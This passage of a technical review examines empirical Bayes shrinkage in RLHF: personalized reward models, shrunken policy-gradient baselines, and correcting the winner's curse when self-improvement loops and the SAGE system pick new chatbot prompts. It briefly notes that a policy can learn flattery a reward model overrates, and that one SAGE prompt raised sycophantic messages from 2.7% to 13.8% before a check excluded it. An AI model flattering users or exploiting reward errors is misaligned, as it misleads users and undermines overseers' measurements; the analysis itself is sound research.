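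In another experiment, Raj relabeled comparisons with the corrected scores and trained new policies on them. Accuracy on comparisons by new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But if each new label depends on which response has the higher corrected score for one rater, the uncorrected scores would give the same labels. The gain would then come from replacing people's noisy labels with the reward model's, not from shrinkage.

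### Where PEBS fails

With about three ratings per person, PEBS predicted worse than the shared line, and Raj recommends using the shared line until a rater has five ratings. A credibility weight should make this cutoff unnecessary, because with the right variances, the shrunken estimate never has a higher expected error than the shared line. Poor variance estimates are a more likely cause of the worse predictions than the bias-variance trade-off, which is Raj's explanation. Three responses can easily have nearly identical scores, which makes the fitted slope almost meaningless, and a few raters with such slopes can distort the estimate of τ².

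PEBS also helped little on MultiPref, where raters use a five-point scale to indicate which of two responses is better and how confident they are. Raj's formula uses a small pilot to forecast the gain. It multiplies the variance among raters by Z, separately for slopes and offsets, and adds the results. On four data sets with continuous ratings, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gains. For MultiPref, the forecast was 17.96% but the actual gain was 0.47%, so the estimated differences among raters hardly helped to predict their later answers. Raj attributes the miss to the assumption of normally distributed effects, which doesn't suit a five-point scale.

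The most dramatic failures came when Raj used other language models as the base for the reward model. These tests used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so five rated attributes such as coherence and verbosity took the place of five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS changed the error on coherence as follows:

| Base model | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium (average of five runs) | 42% lower |
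| Mistral-Small | 20% lower (interval includes zero) |
| Yi-1.5 | 110% higher |
| Llama-3 | 171% higher |

When Raj trained the reward models on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by 42–43% for all four, but the error on verbosity rose by 33–84%. The two reward models that failed on coherence gave many responses nearly the same score, which makes slopes hard to estimate. Five groups are also very few for estimating τ². The failures may therefore be a poor guide to results with 1,394 real raters, but they show that a simple correction can more than double the error when its assumptions don't hold.

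### Pooling what people prefer

A system can rank responses differently for different people only if it estimates what each person likes. Most methods do this with reward factors. They learn a small set of base reward functions from all users, which might come to represent qualities such as brevity or formality, and give each user a weight on each one:

user's score = w_1 × (base score 1) + w_2 × (base score 2) + …

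A new user then needs enough labels to estimate a handful of weights, not a whole reward model.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF, which estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons, with a penalty on the squared weights. This is ridge regularization with zero as the complement of credibility, so PReF shrinks a user's estimated preferences toward none instead of toward the average. It also selects the comparisons for which its estimates are most uncertain, and 15 of these were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

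Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons from each to learn the weights and 15 to test them. The volunteers chose the personalized answer over GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. No volunteer saw an answer optimized for the average user, so some of this preference may reflect changes that nearly everyone liked.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. For new PRISM users with about four labeled examples each, Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) instead fits the weights by ordinary logistic regression and needs a few dozen comparisons.

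Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses a hidden variable for each user. A network takes several of the user's labeled comparisons and outputs a normal distribution for this variable, which the reward model uses as an extra input. The version tested in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero when scoring new responses, so the estimated uncertainty about a user does not affect the scores. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when data are sparse, VPL can learn to ignore the hidden variable. All users then get the same reward model, as if the credibility weight Z were zero.

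*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to credibility weighting. Its network turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's tastes with its own variance, then averages the estimates, weighting each by 1/variance. The variance of the result is 1/Σ(1/variance), so it falls with every added comparison. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than PReF, LoRe and VPL on three benchmarks. But the variance formula doesn't depend on whether the estimates agree, so a user with conflicting choices can look as predictable as one with consistent choices, although the paper set out to distinguish the two.

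Hierarchical Bayesian models are the closest match to empirical Bayes. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses one as a benchmark. The model estimates the mean and covariance of people's weights from other users' choices and uses them as the prior for each new user. A new user with no labels gets the average weights. Because of the covariance, a label about one quality can also change the estimate for another. If people who like short answers also tend to like informal ones, choosing a short answer raises both estimated weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead starts from a prior that gives every quality the same expected weight, so other users' labels don't determine the value that a new user's estimates shrink toward.

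### Do a user's own labels help?

Later tests cast doubt on the early gains. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, retested several methods on PRISM, with about three conversations from each new user. A single shared reward model correctly predicted 64.2% of new users' comparisons, compared with 64.0% for VPL and 63.1% for LoRe. Their own method learns starting weights that one small training step should adapt to each user, which resembles shrinkage toward a shared complement. It reached 64.9% with the older of two base reward models, the fairer comparison because most competing methods also used that model.

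Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report that, according to the LoRe team, a bug in data preparation had affected the published figures. They also tested pooling more directly by splitting each user's weights into a population part and an individual part and penalizing the size of the individual part. The penalty shrinks each user's weights toward the population's, and does so more for users with fewer comparisons. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split for preferences between images.

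On 200 users from the Community Alignment data set, with a median of 225 comparisons each, this model was right about 67% of the time. The pretrained reward model was right 64% of the time, and LoRe fit 99.5% of its training comparisons but was right on only 61% of new ones. Regularization therefore helped a great deal, but the population part accounted for the whole gain, and removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same without the penalty on individual parts, and for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, fitting an individual part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it to as many as 50 was never more accurate than using the population part alone.

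The method can detect individual preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could still have missed preferences that were weaker or that the features represent differently. The features came from a reward model trained on shared preferences, so they may lack information about the qualities people disagree about.

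These results fit those of PEBS. PRISM raters differ consistently in how generous they are, and shrinkage can use those differences. There is much less evidence that their few labels reveal lasting differences in which answers they prefer, and comparisons remove the differences in generosity that PEBS relies on.

### Borrowing from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has had more success. A language model reads three of a user's past choices, describes their tastes, and derives criteria for scoring new responses. The system also sorts users into 50 clusters, called prototypes, and can use the criteria of similar users. The final score is the average score under the user's own criteria plus the average under the similar users' criteria.

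On PRISM, the version with 8 billion parameters was right 65.3% of the time without borrowing scores from similar users, compared with 63.3% for a shared reward model. Scoring each response 16 times with the user's own criteria raised accuracy to 66.7%, and adding scores from eight similar users raised it to 68.1%. But scoring 32 times without borrowing gave 67.7%, so the benefit of borrowing is small and within the margin of error. Borrowing from 16 users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 64.6%.

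The equal weights may be part of the problem. Users with three past choices and users with 300 would both get half of their score from other people, whereas a credibility formula would give other people much less weight for the users with 300. The benchmark also includes only users whose choices looked suitable for personalization, which may explain why P-GenRM found individual tastes where Eldagla and colleagues didn't.

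| Method | What users share | Labels from a new user | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Base reward functions | 10–20 comparisons | 67% win rate over GPT-4o's default answers |
| LoRe (retest) | Base reward functions | About three conversations | 1.1 points below a shared model |
| VPL (retest) | Network that infers the hidden variable | About three conversations | 0.2 points below a shared model |
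| Cai and colleagues | Base functions and starting weights | About three conversations | 0.7 points above a shared model |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Base functions and population weights | 5–50 comparisons | No gain from individual weights |
| P-GenRM | Reward model and prototypes | Three past choices | 2.1 points above a shared model, or 4.8 with repeated scoring and borrowing |

Borrowing from similar users had a clearer advantage for predicting ratings. In Raj's test on held-out conversations, a version of P-GenRM's prototypes lowered the error by 8.13%, while PEBS, which shrinks every user toward the same average, lowered it by 5.88%.

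### Minority raters

PEBS predicted worse than the shared line for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters, or 28.1%. These were probably more often ordinary raters whose few ratings happened to look unusual than the rare, extreme raters Raj describes as harmed by shrinkage. PEBS improves on the shared line for unusual raters because it moves their estimates away from the average and toward their own records. With Raj's variances and six ratings per person, PEBS should on average do worse than the shared line for people whose true offset is within about 6 points of the average. Chance also explains some of the 28.1%, since each person has few test ratings.

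Shrinkage makes estimates for unusual raters less accurate than estimates based on their own ratings alone. With six ratings, this is true on average for raters whose true offset is more than about 18 points from the population's, which would be roughly one rater in ten. Raters from underrepresented groups may also have fewer ratings, in which case PEBS shrinks their estimates more. The limited-translation cap that Efron and Morris proposed would reduce the harm to such raters.

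Errors in the slope can be more serious. Suppose the population slope is 8 and one rater's true slope is −4, because that person dislikes what the reward model scores highly. Even if the slope fitted to the rater's six ratings is exactly −4, shrinkage with a K of 21 moves it to about 5.3, and PEBS predicts that the rater will like the answers they dislike. The shrunken slope would turn negative only after more than 42 ratings. A single shared reward model would make the same mistake however many ratings the person gave.

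A developer could instead shrink minority raters toward the average of similar people, but choosing the groups is difficult. Raj compared raters' slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation. Only the relation between gender and offset was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation. Raj tested how people use a rating scale, so the result doesn't rule out demographic differences in which answers they prefer.

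Estimating a small group's average also takes many raters, not just many ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzes POPQUORN, a data set of people's ratings of texts. In a model without an offset for each rater, non-binary raters' ratings were 0.235 points lower than men's (standard error 0.060). Adding the offsets barely changed the difference, to 0.229, but raised the standard error to 0.215. The first model's standard error was too small because the model treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent evidence.

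Zhang and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM neglects small groups by computing its accuracy on PRISM separately for each prototype's group of users. The groups had between 18 and 930 test examples, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. The average over groups was 65.2%, almost the same as the average over all examples, so small groups did about as well as large ones. But the groups came from the system's own descriptions of users. If those descriptions were wrong about a minority's tastes, the system could have scattered those people among the larger groups.

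On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy. This low figure may partly reflect chance, because picking the worst results after the test selects for bad luck. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would average about 37% by chance alone. A more informative check would take raters with long records, hide all but six of each person's ratings, apply shrinkage, and compare the predictions with the hidden ratings for people at different distances from the average.

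## Shrinkage in policy training and in choosing among tested changes

Some uses of shrinkage adjust other estimates and leave the reward model's scores unchanged. A training algorithm must estimate how well the policy usually does on each prompt, and a developer testing changes to a system must estimate how much each change helps. Each of these estimates often rests on little data, but there are many similar estimates to pool it with.

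### Shrinking the baseline

In policy-gradient training, each update changes the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a *baseline*, usually the average reward for that prompt. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the policy solves a problem 90% of the time. Without a baseline, every correct answer gets a large update, even though the policy usually succeeds. These updates largely cancel over many samples, but over a few samples they are mostly noise. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer's update is weighted by 0.1 and a wrong answer's by −0.9.

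If the reward has a true average of μ and a variance of σ², then

average squared push = σ² + (baseline − μ)².

In the example, this is 0.90 without a baseline and 0.09 with a perfect one. A more accurate baseline generally reduces the noise in the gradient, though the noise also depends on the size of each response's gradient.

Developers often sample only two to eight responses per prompt, so the prompt's average reward is a poor estimate of μ. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, shrink it toward the average across prompts. For a batch of n prompts with m responses each,

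baseline = (1 − λ) × (average of the prompt's other responses) + λ × (average of the other prompts),

where λ = [(n − 1)/n] × v/(v + τ²) and v = σ²/(m − 1).

Here σ² is averaged over prompts, and τ² is the variance of the prompts' true average rewards. Apart from the factor (n − 1)/n, λ is 1 − Z.

The formula uses only other responses' rewards, which keeps the gradient unbiased. If b is a constant, the average of b × ∇log π(y) over the policy's responses y is b times the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The average is also zero for a random b that doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave a response's own reward out of its baseline, and leave the whole prompt out when they estimate λ. This keeps the gradient unbiased even though the shrunken baseline is a biased estimate of μ.

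Without shrinkage, with m responses per prompt, error in the baseline adds σ²/(m − 1) to the average squared push, which is 1/m of the total. By this rough measure, even a perfect baseline would remove only half of the noise with two responses and an eighth with eight. On a fixed policy, the shrunken baseline reduced the gradient's squared error by 12.5% with two responses, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. The paper also reports reductions of 11% to 67% during training, but those figures compare separate runs whose policies had diverged.

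Accuracy also improved, with relative gains of 2.3–5.5% on mathematics benchmarks and reported gains of 4.8–15.2% on logic puzzles. In the most careful comparison, which used a small model trained on grade-school problems with five random seeds per setting, the shrunken baseline raised final accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on 700,000 comparisons. Win rates on three chat benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 56.7%, from 5.6% to 7.4% and from 20.2% to 23.4%. A learned reward model's average score can differ between prompts for no meaningful reason, because comparisons don't determine it. These differences do little harm here because they increase τ², which makes the formula shrink less.

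### When every attempt fails

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, shrink the same quantity in a modified version of GRPO. Their complement is a running average of the policy's rewards over all of training so far. However, the algorithm then subtracts the batch's average training signal from every response's signal, and this cancels the running average. Before that step, the signal for a reward r is

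r − (1 − λ) × (prompt average) − λ × (running average).

Its average over the batch is λ × (batch average − running average). Subtracting that leaves

r − (1 − λ) × (prompt average) − λ × (batch average).

EBPO therefore shrinks toward the average of the current batch, much as Zeng and colleagues do.

This also explains why the order of the training data mattered. When Han and colleagues grouped problems by topic, the batch average became an average for similar problems. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with EBPO then averaged 64.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.0% when they shuffled the training problems. GRPO averaged 58.7% when trained on the topic-ordered data. With a 14-billion-parameter model, EBPO only matched GRPO when trained on shuffled problems, and topic ordering added about two points, so most of the improvement came from a better complement.

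EBPO is also meant to learn from prompts on which every attempt fails. GRPO gets no signal from a group with identical rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer-checking, notes that such groups are common even when the checker is correct. Under EBPO, if λ is 0.3 and the batch's success rate is 50%, each attempt in a group where all fail gets an advantage of −0.15 before rescaling.

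All the failed attempts get the same penalty, so this signal doesn't favor the better ones, although Han and colleagues call it informative. If the policy could never solve the problem, the penalties' effects would average zero over repeated sampling, for the same reason that a constant baseline adds no bias, so the penalties would only add noise.

The benefit of EBPO was largest for small groups, as credibility theory would predict:

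| Responses per prompt | GRPO, average accuracy | EBPO, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 65.5% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| 32 | 62.9% | 62.4% |

The 11-point gain with eight responses is probably inflated. GRPO did worse with eight responses than with four, which suggests large differences between training runs. EBPO also divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so shrinkage may not account for all of the gain.

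### A steadier gradient toward the same reward

Neither method corrects an error in the reward. A shrunken baseline makes the gradient less noisy, but the gradient still points, on average, toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates flattery, the policy may learn to flatter sooner.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. The policy converges on correct answers if the checker accepts a larger share of them than of wrong answers, and on wrong answers if the reverse is true. In the first case, the mistakes only slow convergence. Training runs on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same reversal. Reducing the noise in the gradient doesn't change either share, so it can't change which answers the policy converges on.

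Real errors can be worse than random ones, because a checker may accept one particular kind of wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to studies that flip rewards at random. In its tests on data with real errors, two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than plain GRPO. Both techniques leave the wrong rewards in place, as shrinking the baseline does, though neither is a form of shrinkage.

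Zeng and colleagues measured only the final policies' win rates, so their chatbot experiment can't show whether a shrunken baseline affects overoptimization. A proper test would compare gold scores with and without shrinkage at equal KL divergence. Comparing them at equal training steps could mislead, because a method that moves the policy faster along the same curve of gold score against KL could look better early in training and worse later.

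### Keeping the best of several changes

Shrinkage affects selection more directly when a developer tests several changes and keeps the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of questions, and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The researchers used 600 other questions to measure the true effects.

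If the errors are normal and average zero, the best-measured rewrite's gain is too high by

(1 − Z) × w × κ

on average. Here w is the standard deviation of the measured effects around their common average, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (1.03 for four). Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and so do the measurement errors with 16 questions. Then Z is 0.5, w is 9.9, and the overstatement is about 5 points. With 256 questions it would be about 0.4.

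Adopting only changes that appear to help makes the bias worse. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points and the measurement has a standard error of 7 points, the rewrite has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, its apparent gain averages 3.7 points. In the main experiment, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 reused questions than on other questions.

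Shrinkage suggests a stricter rule, which is to adopt the best candidate only if its shrunken effect is positive. If proposed changes have an average effect of μ and the candidates' errors are independent, this means

measured gain > −μ × σ²/τ².

If rewrites lower accuracy by 10 points on average and σ and τ are both 7 points, a rewrite has to gain more than 10 points in testing for its shrunken estimate to be above zero. Shrinkage can change the decision to adopt a rewrite even when every candidate has the same Z, because keeping the current instruction has a known effect of zero.

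In single decisions on fresh sets of 16 questions, adopting every change that looked like an improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A rule with a prior from separate pilot runs did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. A significance test with a threshold tuned on pilot data did almost as well, so the benefit came more from adopting fewer changes than from the Bayesian formula.

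The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 questions, loops that used the pilot prior ended 2.1 points below those that adopted every apparent improvement (standard error 1.1), possibly because the loops reused their questions. An instruction adopted partly by luck keeps its inflated score. Later rewrites already have to beat that score, so a stricter rule may reject real improvements.

Shrinkage did help the loops report their progress. The table gives the bias and the root-mean-square error of three estimates of the total gain, in percentage points:

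| Estimate | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain on the reused questions | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Gain after shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Gain on 64 unused questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all the average bias, but with 16 questions it still left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. All the rewrites in a round are tested on the same questions and compared with the same incumbent's inflated score, so comparing them with each other can't reveal an error they share. Checking the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions took 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth of the loop's budget, and was much more accurate.

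### Eight updates to a chatbot

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar correction to a deployed product. SAGE is a system of language-model agents that looks for problems in a chatbot's conversations and proposes new system prompts. Its developers ran it for eight cycles on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle they tested one to three new prompts on real users for about 48 hours. Among the prompts that passed safety checks, they adopted the one with the largest measured improvement in next-day retention, the share of users who return the next day.

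Compounding the measured improvements gives a total gain of 29.4%. To correct for selection, the developers fitted a normal prior to all 19 prompts they had tested. The true effects had an estimated mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the typical standard error was 3.05%.

| Cycle | Standard error | Z | Measured gain | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
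| 5 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 2.16 | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The shrunken gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%. In cycle 3, no new prompt beat the old one.

More than half of the corrected gain comes from the complement, since seven improvements of 1.02% would compound to 7.4%. The interval leaves out the uncertainty in that average, which has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points with 19 prompts. Including it widens the interval to roughly 1% to 27%, so the evidence for some improvement is weaker than the paper suggests.

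The developers chose prompts from the raw results, so the correction changed only the reported gain. Ranking by shrunken gains could have led to different choices. With a positive prior mean and a typical standard error, the earlier rule would adopt a prompt even if its measured performance was up to 2.7% worse than the current one's. The self-improvement loops needed a stricter threshold because most of their rewrites were harmful.

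Shrinkage also doesn't test whether retention is the right goal. In cycle 4, one prompt had an acceptable effect on retention but raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8%. A separate check detected the increase and excluded the prompt.

### Where the prior comes from

Meta's study of 167 online experiments had far more trials from which to estimate a prior, and shrinkage brought the experiments' results closer to those of their replications. Mudd and colleagues also simulated priors with the wrong mean or with tails that were too thin. Ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was right. Giving each experiment its own multiplier on the prior variance made the estimates less sensitive to a wrong prior.

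The replications are good evidence of accuracy but a weaker test of correction for selection, because selection doesn't seem to have distorted these experiments much. The raw results' 90% intervals already had 92% coverage.

With the right prior, a posterior mean needs no further correction when a company picks winners among many different changes. Mudd and colleagues point out that it does need correction when the company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests, because the true effect stays fixed while selection favors lucky results. A developer who reruns an evaluation until a model passes has the same problem.

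Online experiments suit empirical Bayes because each one estimates the same kind of effect, on the same scale, with a standard error that follows from random assignment. Baselines have similar advantages, since a batch of 64 prompts with four responses each provides 64 groups with repeated observations, and the next batch adds 64 more. PEBS likewise had more than a thousand raters with several ratings each.

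Regions of behavior rarely have this, because their boundaries have to be chosen and many comparisons have only one label. Rewards in a batch are also direct observations of the quantity the baseline estimates, whereas a reward model's scores are not direct observations of quality.

A prior can also go out of date as optimization proceeds. In one setting of the self-improvement study, the first round of rewrites raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points in the pilot runs, while later rewrites lowered it by 9.4. A rule that instead estimated its prior from the loop's own few candidates ended 6.2 points below simple acceptance in one small test. With a prior borrowed from another task, the Bayesian rule did no better than an ordinary significance test. A policy in training also moves into new regions, so a developer would need fresh, repeated labels from many regions to keep the prior current.
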